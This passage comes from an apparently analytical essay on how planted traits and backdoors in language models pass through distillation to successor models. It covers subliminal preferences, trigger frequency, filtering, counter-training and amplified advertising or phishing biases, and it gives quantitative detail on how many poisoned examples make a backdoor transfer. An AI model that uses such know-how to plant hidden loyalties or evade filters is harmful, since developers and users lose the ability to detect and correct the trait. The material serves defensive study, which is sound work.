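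At generation ten the probe still read 0.575, while the owl rate was down to 0.211 of its starting level. The readings closely followed a power law, in which the reading at generation *k* is proportional to

*k*^(−0.11)

Under this formula, each doubling of the number of generations lowers the reading by about 7%. When fitted to generations one to seven, the formula predicted 0.589, 0.582 and 0.575 for the next three, and the actual readings were 0.587, 0.583 and 0.575. If the formula kept working, the reading would be 0.51 at generation 30 and 0.45 at generation 100. If the retention factor instead stayed constant at 0.985, its average over the last five steps, the reading would fall to 0.15 by generation 100.

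In a fourth lineage, the owl preference never reached the students, but the probe still read 15% to 18% of their seed model's value. The probe must therefore also detect other changes that students pick up from an owl-loving teacher, so it doesn't directly measure the preference.

### A trait that depends on the system prompt

Chat models usually receive a *system prompt*, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. The students had trained with Qwen's default one, which tells the model that it is Qwen, a helpful assistant from Alibaba Cloud. When Vo and colleagues changed only this prompt, the owls almost disappeared from the generation-ten students' answers. The probe reading fell as well, but it stayed positive on every question in every lineage:

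| System prompt during the test | Answers that mention an owl | Probe reading, relative to the default prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 38 of 180 | 1 |
| "You are ChatGPT, a helpful assistant made by OpenAI." | 3 of 180 | 0.67 |
| Empty | 0 of 180 | 0.30 |

The first successors already showed this. With an empty system prompt, they mentioned an owl in only 2 of 180 answers, while the seed models did so in 80%. Learning the preference through numbers apparently made it depend on the prompt that accompanied those numbers.

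Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the same dependence on the system prompt in single-step experiments. In one setup, students trained with a ChatGPT system prompt named the wolf in 97.9% of answers when given that prompt again, but in only 0.9% when given Qwen's default prompt. A developer who tests a successor with a different prompt from the one used in training could easily miss a trait that is still there.

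Vo and colleagues tested whether the students had lost the preference without the default prompt or were just not showing it. They used *steering*, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it writes. They measured how a generation-ten student's activations differed from the original Qwen's under the default prompt, then added that difference to the original Qwen's activations while it answered with an empty prompt. Averaged over the three lineages, the steered Qwen mentioned an owl in 18.9% of its answers. The same procedure with students from the control lineage and the fourth lineage produced no mentions of owls.

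So the students' training had created a shift that can produce the trait without the default prompt. This doesn't prove that the silent students had a complete but suppressed preference, because the researchers measured the shift with the default prompt present and added it at a strength nearly equal to the size of the activations. Without the prompt, a student's own shift may be too small to change its answers. The table fits this explanation, since mentions of owls decline along with the probe reading. If the shift must exceed some threshold to affect answers, the trait could vanish from a lineage's answers while the probe reading is still slowly declining.

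It also matters whether a model can pass the trait on when its own answers don't show it. Vo and colleagues suggest continuing a chain past the point where the trait stops appearing in the answers, but they haven't done so.

### How much depends on the surviving data

The amount of data that passed the filter depended heavily on the random seed. Vo and colleagues trained eight seed models that differed only in their random seed, and all eight named the owl every time. But the share of their replies to number prompts that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, because some models kept writing text instead of numbers. Two of the eight were below 2.5%.

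The researchers chose one of the three main lineages in advance and picked the other two because a large share of their seed models' replies passed the filter. The reported rates therefore describe chains in which the trait had a good chance of lasting, and the rates might be much lower for a randomly chosen seed model.

The fourth lineage's seed model was the one at 1.5%, which left only 444 examples for the first student. To check whether the small number of examples explained the lineage's poor result, the researchers trained new students on 444 examples from a lineage that had worked. The owl rate fell from 36.7% to 3.9%, too close to the original Qwen's 2.5% on those questions to tell apart. On the main set of test questions, students mentioned owls in 1.7% of answers after training on 1,857 examples, 15% after 4,467 and 53% after the full set of about 19,700. This fits with *Why Subliminal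 Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), which observes that demonstrations of the effect usually rely on tens of thousands of examples.

A strict filter can therefore stop a subliminal trait just by leaving too little data, at least until the developer generates more. It may also weaken the signal in the data that remains. One variant of the seed model, with more trainable weights, mentioned owls in 83% of a sample of its number replies. A student trained on the 4,467 replies that passed the filter mentioned an owl in one of 60 answers, compared with 15% when the same number of replies came from the usual seed model. The filter may have left mainly replies in which the preference was least active, but one student is too little evidence to be confident of this.

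Ten generations are also too few to distinguish a trait that is slowly disappearing from one that levels off. Vo and colleagues fitted a curve of each kind to the owl rates. One falls by about 9% per generation indefinitely, and the other levels off at 23%. The second fits only slightly better, and the ten points depend on one another. The first curve would reach 3% or 4% by generation 30, so a longer experiment could probably show which curve is right.

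The study covers one harmless trait in one model, and every generation started again from the same base model. Subliminal learning depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model, which they usually wouldn't if a company pretrained a new one for each generation.

### The dispute over low-rank finetuning

All of these owl students trained with *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which keeps the model's original weights fixed and learns a correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, whose shorter side is the *rank*. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full finetuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000. If subliminal learning happened only with LoRA, a developer could avoid it by finetuning all the weights.

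Nief and colleagues trained students on 10,000 number sequences at many LoRA ranks. Transfer rose and then fell as the rank increased, peaking at rank 8 for the cat trait and rank 64 for the owl, eagle and wolf traits. It disappeared under full finetuning. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA settings and an unreliable way for a trait to spread.

Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of animal preferences under full finetuning, in three models, but they interpret this differently. They think a fully finetuned student still learns the teacher's steering vector, but too weakly for the preference to show. In a follow-up that supports this, they gave the teacher a strong steering vector for a style, such as talking like a pirate, and fully finetuned students picked up the style from number sequences, though less often than students trained with LoRA.

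Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute that transfer rises and then falls as rank increases. Smaller ranks need larger learning rates in their setup, so they tuned the learning rate for each rank to compare them fairly. Transfer then fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time and a fully finetuned student 3%. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports that AI research agents had also found the rise and fall, so the pattern seems reproducible, but this doesn't settle whether rank or the choice of learning rate causes it.

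Feng and colleagues think the effect of LoRA is one example of a more general effect of *regularization*, which is any limit on how freely training can fit the data. Low rank is one such limit, and a penalty on large weight changes is another. A rank-256 student barely acquired the preference without a penalty, but with a suitable one it acquired the preference about as strongly as a rank-8 student trained without a penalty. Adding more distinct examples also increased transfer, while repeating a small set did not. The researchers hypothesize that a student with little freedom can't fit every sequence separately, so it learns a simple change that accounts for many of them, such as the teacher's preference. They also suspect that more complex traits may need less regularization.

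Feng and colleagues say full finetuning needs orders of magnitude more data than LoRA at rank 2. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) also found that the amount of data had a large effect in a model that handles both images and text, although they used LoRA. Training on 10,000 number sequences moved the model's internal representation of unrelated images 0.8% of the way towards its representation of images of the teacher's favourite thing, and training on 100,000 moved it 5.4% of the way.

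A company's post-training data can easily be orders of magnitude larger than the sets in these experiments, so the trait's failure to transfer under full finetuning is only somewhat reassuring. Nief and colleagues' result is sound for the amounts of data they used, but "artifact" seems too strong if penalties and extra data produce the same effect. A new base model looks like better protection, since Blank and colleagues found no transfer between different base models and Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer.

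### When the inherited trait differs from the planted one

A subliminal trait may also change as it passes from teacher to student. Amjith and colleagues compared teachers that loved cats with teachers that hated them. Asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-lovers named a cat in 42% of answers and students of the cat-haters in 39%, up from 8% in the original model. The students had mostly inherited the topic and not the attitude. With the colour crimson, they inherited the attitude too. Students of teachers that loved crimson named it as their favourite colour 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students of teachers that hated it.

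Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tracked 30 related traits at a time, such as 30 colours. In 678 of 900 cases, at least one other trait gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that liked emerald could raise the probability that its student would answer "green" more than the probability of "emerald". The teacher's own trait still gained the most in 25% of cases, compared with the roughly 3% expected by chance.

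If loyalties behave like colours and animals, a loyalty to one official could turn into a preoccupation with that official or a preference for the whole party. A developer who tests only for the original loyalty might miss either. Amjith and colleagues offer a tool that doesn't require the developer to guess the trait in advance. It translates the changes in a student's weights into the words those changes make more likely, and it identified the trait of nearly every student they tested. They haven't shown that it works on a loyalty, which is harder to sum up in a word.

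### Filtering ordinary text and agent transcripts

Companies train assistants on answers and on records of completed tasks, where a trait has more room to show and a filter has more to catch. Draganov and colleagues tested answers to everyday instructions in 2026, in experiments that Feng and colleagues describe and extend. They told the teacher model to favour something, such as the United Kingdom, then removed every answer that referred to it, using fixed rules and a model judge that was told what to look for and flagged even subtle signs. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference, in some cases even when their base model differed from the teacher's.

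Later work found subtle traces of the preference in the surviving answers, which people and model judges could often spot by reading. The filter had missed some evidence, so this result is less mysterious than the one with numbers, and a better filter might work. But a trait that is faintly present in ordinary language can spread without a shared base model, so switching to a new base model wouldn't protect a company from it.

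Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, reports a similar failure with transcripts of AI agents using software tools. Some of the transcripts included harmful actions, such as shutting down another agent's process. Dixit finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on several versions, each with about 1,000 transcripts, and measured how often the resulting model leaked confidential information in a test scenario:

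| Training transcripts | Leaked information |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 4.6% |
| A public set of tool-use examples | 7.3% |
| Written without harmful actions from the start | 15.5% |
| Written with harmful actions, which a model then removed | 24.6% |
| Written with harmful actions, left in place | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful actions from the transcripts made almost no difference. But training on transcripts that never contained any was enough to produce more than half of the increase over the original model. Only the 9 points between 15.5% and 24.6% can reflect a harmful tendency that survived the filter, and other differences between the two sets could explain some of that gap. As Dixit acknowledges, each main test used a single prompt, so the figures could change with a different scenario.

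Both studies covered only one generation. They show that a filter aimed at visible content can fail on realistic data, but they don't provide a retention factor for later generations.

### Training against an inherited trait

A developer who can't remove a trait from the data can add examples of the opposite behaviour, a method called counter-training. Suppose 1,000 training answers concern the principal and 40% of them favour it. If the developer adds 3,000 neutral answers to similar questions, the share favouring the principal falls to 10%.

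Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* suggests that filtering will work better for some traits than for others. The essay is about behaviour in general and argues that current models' behaviour will carry over into later ones by default. One route is what it calls direct inertia, in which a model passes on its behaviour through data without anyone intending it. The essay answers the objection that developers mostly select a predecessor's answers for correctness, and can replace the few that express values, by pointing out that tendencies have survived this sort of selection. In one experiment, researchers told a model to look for ways to cheat on problems, then kept only the reasoning from attempts in which it hadn't cheated. A model trained on that reasoning still became more inclined to cheat.

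The essay also draws on the idea that a model learns what kind of character would have written its training text. Under this view, training on a predecessor's answers teaches the new model to resemble its predecessor even on topics those answers don't cover.

Forethought expects developers to overcome inertia fairly easily when a behaviour is noticeable and well defined, because they can write training data against it. Abstract attitudes and goals could be much harder to change quickly. The essay makes this argument tentatively, and the experiments it cites show that models inherit tendencies but don't show that counter-training fails to remove them. It cites no experiment that compares the two cases directly by planting a narrow habit and a broad goal at the same strength and counting how many opposing examples it takes to remove each.

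There is still good reason to expect counter-training to work less well on a broad loyalty than on a verbal tic. A neutral answer is evidence against a loyalty only if a loyal model would have answered differently. Almost any answer without the tic meets the equivalent condition, but loyal and neutral models answer most questions alike, so the developer has to find the questions on which they differ. Counter-training on the wrong questions might only teach a model when not to show its loyalty. Lamerton and Roger taught a model this deliberately, using ordinary, well-behaved conversations, when they planted a narrow loyalty. Nief and colleagues' results on system prompts suggest a related risk, that training on examples with one prompt would change behaviour mainly under that prompt.

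Inheritance can also help a developer. An impartial predecessor's answers are training data for impartiality, and Forethought lists impartiality and the absence of loyalty to small groups among the few traits that seem worth establishing early. For behaviours that may need to change later, the essay recommends preparing the training data and tests in advance. That would speed up a planned change, but developers can't prepare data to counter a loyalty they haven't noticed.

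## Traits that appear only under a trigger

A conditional trait appears only in response to a *trigger*, such as a password, the name of a company or a type of task. Counter-training against a loyalty is hard when the developer doesn't know its trigger, but an unknown trigger also makes it harder for the loyalty to reach the next model. If none of the prompts used to generate training data contains the trigger, the model answers them much as a neutral model would. A successor that restarts from a clean base model then has no visible examples of the trait to copy.

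### How often the prompts contain the trigger

The expected number of examples is the number of prompts, times the share that contain the trigger, times the rate at which the model responds to it. If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger and the model always responds, a million outputs hold about ten examples. They would almost never contain none by chance, but ten may be too few to teach the successor anything. Souly and colleagues' crude backdoor failed with 100 examples and worked with 250. A password could be a much rarer trigger than this, because an attacker doesn't want anyone to type it by accident.

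A loyalty triggered by a topic comes up more often. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimated what share of ordinary training prompts touch on subjects an attacker might target, such as Donald Trump. Their four estimates ranged from 0.00% to 0.24%, for data sets of about 160,000 to 3.2 million prompts. They also planted five kinds of backdoor, each with three behaviours, in 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. In 12 of the 15 cases the model responded to its trigger at least 85% of the time, but the planted behaviour appeared in at most 0.45% of the models' answers to ordinary prompts. Poisoning the first model more heavily wouldn't help the attacker much, because whoever chooses the prompts determines how often the trigger comes up.

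Liang and colleagues conclude that training on synthetic data strongly resists standard poisoning attacks. That seems right for passwords, but less so for topics if the number of examples matters more than their share. The 0.24% came from a set of 939,343 prompts, so about 2,250 of them touched on the topic. The table compares four triggers, assuming the model always responds. The first and third shares are only illustrations:

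| What sets the trait off | Share of prompts | Examples in a million outputs | Outputs needed for 250 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare string | 0.001% | 10 | 25 million |
| One narrow topic | 0.24% | 2,400 | About 104,000 |
| A broad subject, such as health | 5% | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Any conversation | 100% | 1 million | 250 |

A subtle loyalty would probably need many more than 250 examples, which would raise every figure in the last column proportionally. The trigger can also be narrower than its topic. Lamerton and Roger's model favoured a politician only when the user already held extreme views, so most prompts about that politician would produce no examples.

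Topics also survive rewriting better than odd strings do. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), a model rewrote poisoned web text. This removed the signal from unnatural strings but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs.

### Sampled text and full probabilities

A backdoor can fail to transfer even when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, which carry more information than its text. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested six standard backdoors that made Llama 2 models comply with harmful requests. They distilled each backdoored teacher into a clean Llama 2 Chat 7B student, using the teacher's probabilities on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions. With the trigger present, the teachers complied with 10% to 93% of harmful requests, and no student complied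 with more than 6%. Adding the trigger raised a student's rate by at most 3 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from chance with 300 test requests. The researchers attribute this to the rarity of the trigger words, which occurred in about 1% of the Alpaca instructions or fewer.

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared the two methods directly. They finetuned Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B to refuse any request that contained a trigger, which worked at least 98.5% of the time. Each teacher then taught a fresh copy of its own base model and a smaller model from the same family. The students trained on 3,000 number sequences or 3,000 answers to ordinary questions, and learned either from the sampled text or from the teacher's 1,000 likeliest tokens at each position. The table gives the percentage of triggered prompts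 that each model refused, averaged over four triggers:

| Student | Before training | Text: numbers | Text: answers | Probabilities: numbers | Probabilities: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 9.8 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 10.9 |
| Gemma-4B | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 15.9 | 54.3 |
| Gemma-2B | 3.4 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 7.0 | 30.8 |

Students that learned from sampled text refused no more often on average than models with no such training. Most refusals by the other students depended on the trigger. Students in the last column refused an average of 31% of prompts with the trigger, but only about 4% of the same prompts without it. The highest rate, 85.5%, came from a trigger built from common words. De Muri and colleagues also found that such triggers transfer better than rare ones.

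Sampled text could still carry a broader change. The researchers finetuned other teachers on the training questions of ARC-Challenge, a science test. A Qwen3-0.6B student trained only on number sequences from one of these teachers scored 56.3% on the test, compared with 47.4% for a student whose teacher hadn't been finetuned on the questions. But the Gemma students' scores hardly changed, and most of the study's results come from one training run each.

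The teacher's probabilities carry more information about a backdoor than its sampled answers do, because a sampled answer records only the token the teacher happened to choose. Suppose planting a backdoor raises the chance that the teacher opens an ordinary answer with a refusal from 0.01% to 0.1%. A set of 3,000 sampled answers would then contain about three refusals on average, and 5% of such sets would contain none. A student trained on the probabilities would instead receive the raised probability of a refusal in all 3,000 answers. That probability also varies with the wording of the prompt, which gives the student evidence about what the trigger is.

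By this reasoning, sampled text is a noisy version of the same signal, so a much larger amount of it should also work. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Beyond Owls*. They finetuned Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French when the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The teacher then wrote number sequences with no names or French, and students with the same base model trained on them. Three students that learned from the probabilities for about 90,000 sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, compared with 95.5% for their teachers. The students never answered in French when the prompt had a male name or no name. They also answered in French on 20.2% of prompts with female names that their teachers hadn't trained on.

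One student learned instead from 4.5 million sequences of sampled numbers. It first answered a female-name prompt in French after about 3.4 million training examples. It answered 17% of these prompts in French near the end of training and 8.5% at the last checkpoint. The two runs show that a conditional trait can pass to a student whose training data never contain the trigger. But Dubiński and colleagues planted the backdoor in this student's teacher by a different method, so we can't tell from the runs exactly how much text makes up for the missing probabilities.

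This is hard to reconcile with De Muri and colleagues' results, and so are Mansurov and colleagues' results for rare triggers, which reached 41.5% to 46% in Gemma-4B when it learned from probabilities on ordinary questions. The behaviours tested may explain part of the difference. Chat models can already refuse requests and can often answer in French, whereas complying with harmful requests goes against a student's safety training. Most of De Muri and colleagues' teachers also had weak backdoors. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

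### Whether the student learns its teacher's trigger

A student that refuses when the trigger appears may not have inherited the rule from its teacher. It might refuse after any odd string, or it might have learned the rule from triggered prompts in the data without needing the teacher. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to distinguish these cases.

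The trigger was a rare two-letter string, placed either at a random point in the prompt or at the end, and the planted response was a fixed refusal. The measure was *selectivity*, the refusal rate with the trigger minus the average refusal rate with six other two-letter strings. A model that refuses 96% of the time with the trigger and 51% with the other strings has a selectivity of 0.45. A model that refuses equally often with both has a selectivity of zero, however high its refusal rate with the trigger.

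The teachers had 3 or 4 billion parameters and the students 0.5 or 1 billion. Each student trained on 3,000 prompts, of which 150 contained the trigger, using both the teacher's text and its probabilities. For comparison, other students trained with no teacher. They saw the same prompts with human answers, except that the researchers supplied the refusal for the 150 triggered ones. Each figure below averages three runs:

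| Model family and trigger position | Teacher refuses: trigger / other strings | Student refuses: trigger / other strings | Selectivity, teacher → student | Selectivity with no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 96% / 51% | 16% / 19% | 0.45 → −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Llama, random | 100% / 38% | 47% / 28% | 0.61 → 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Gemma, random | 100% / 14% | 79% / 26% | 0.86 → 0.54 | 0.10 |
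| Qwen, end | 100% / 99% | 95% / 44% | 0.01 → 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama, end | 100% / 71% | 97% / 6% | 0.29 → 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, end | 100% / 13% | 97% / 17% | 0.87 → 0.81 | 0.77 |

When the trigger came at the end, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well without a teacher, so they inherited very little of it. The Qwen student, the smallest of the three, needed the teacher. Students that trained on the teacher's text without its probabilities reached a selectivity of 0.40, so most of the teacher's help came through the text.

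The teacher's text may have helped for reasons that have little to do with the backdoor. The text-only and no-teacher students trained on the same refusals and differed only in the 2,850 ordinary answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest that the style of its own model family is easier for a small model to learn than human writing, which may leave it more capacity to learn the few poisoned examples. They haven't tested this by rewriting the human answers in the teacher's style.

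When the trigger was at random positions, the students distinguished it from other strings less well than their teachers did. The Gemma student still refused most prompts containing the trigger, but it refused almost twice as often as its teacher on prompts with other strings. It also gave the planted refusal on 5.8% of prompts with no added string, up from 0.2%. The Qwen student lost the rule altogether. When the trigger was at the end, the Qwen and Llama students distinguished it better than their teachers did. The Qwen teacher refused after almost any two letters, while its student refused after the wrong two letters less than half the time.

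Which trigger positions work in a student seems to depend more on the student's data than on the teacher's rule. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end of the prompt also refused 44% to 89% of the time when it appeared inside the prompt. Their students, which had seen it only at the end, refused 10% to 14% of the time when it appeared inside. A developer who knows how a teacher's backdoor works could test the student with the trigger in the wrong position and wrongly conclude that the student has no backdoor.

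These results depend on triggered prompts in the data. Without them, selectivity was within 0.004 of zero for every family and both trigger positions. With the trigger at the end, 60 triggered prompts were too few for the Qwen student and 150 were enough, although their share of the data also rose. A secret string is unlikely to appear in five percent of a developer's prompts unless an attacker put it there. The no-teacher students show that an attacker who can also write the answers may not need a backdoored teacher.

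### Students that exceed their teachers

A bias tied to a type of task is much easier to pass on, because ordinary prompts include the task. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, planted advertisements for a fictional company, Gibble, in a Gemma2-9B teacher. They then trained a Gemma2-2B student on the teacher's text. In one version the advertisements were meant to appear only in summaries of product reviews, and in the other they were meant to appear everywhere. The table gives the share of answers that advertised Gibble, averaged over three runs:

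| Where the advertisements were meant to appear | Tested on | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review summaries only | Review summaries | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| Review summaries only | Other tasks | 0% | 0% |
| Everywhere | The student's training tasks | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| Everywhere | Tasks neither model had trained on | 5.6% | 33.4% |

The increase on review summaries is smaller than the variation between runs (about 10 points for the teacher and 7 for the student). It is more convincing alongside the researchers' other tests, where students also exceeded teachers from other model families. For example, a Qwen2-7B student advertised Gibble in 74.6% of review summaries, compared with 55.6% for its Gemma2-9B teacher. A trait also grew under full finetuning, not just low-rank finetuning. The rate of a planted phishing link rose from 82.8% in the fully finetuned teacher to 92.2% in the student.

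The sixfold increase on unfamiliar tasks is well outside the variation between runs, and the amount of biased data probably explains much of it. The teacher's training data had only 50 poisoned examples among 10,000, so almost all of its examples contained no advertisement. The student trained on 5,000 of the teacher's answers, and at a rate of 69.2%, about 3,460 of them contained an advertisement. With so few counterexamples, training would have favored mentioning Gibble in every answer.

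A loyalty that acts throughout a common task could spread in the same way. The number of examples the attacker planted would then matter less than the number the first model writes. The version limited to review summaries didn't leak into other tasks, so a student can learn a condition accurately when its data contain many examples that meet the condition and many that don't.

### Why one-step rates can't be multiplied

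All these experiments stop after one teacher and one student, and no published study appears to have followed a triggered trait any further. Later generations can't reliably be predicted by raising the ratio of the student's rate to the teacher's to a power. For the advertisements on unfamiliar tasks, that ratio is about 6, so the next student would have to advertise Gibble in 200% of its answers, which is impossible.

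Multiplying by the same factor each generation can also give wrong predictions when the factor is below 1. In Sumit and colleagues' Qwen runs with the trigger at the end, refusals on triggered prompts fell from 99.5% to 95%. If each of ten generations lost the same proportion, the rate would end at about 63%. But a student that refuses 95% of 150 triggered prompts gives its successor about 143 examples, nearly as many as it was trained on, so the next rate might again be close to 95%. With the trigger at random positions, the Qwen student refused 16% of triggered prompts and would pass on only 24 examples. Multiplication predicts that the next model would keep about a sixth of that rate, but it might well learn nothing about the trigger from so few examples.

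The trait may also stop being conditional. If the Gemma student from the random-position runs answered the same mix of prompts for a third model, it would refuse about 119 of the 150 triggered prompts. It would also refuse 5.8% of the 2,850 ordinary prompts, or about 165, where its teacher would have refused about six. The third model would therefore train on more refusals without the trigger than with it. If only one prompt in 100,000 contained the trigger, a million outputs would include about eight triggered refusals and 58,000 others. Some of the untriggered refusals may just be a small model's general tendency to over-refuse, but a third model would still learn from them.

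A loyalty that began to appear without its trigger would be easier for a developer to notice, because it would show up in ordinary conversations. It could also pass to the next model through outputs produced without the trigger.
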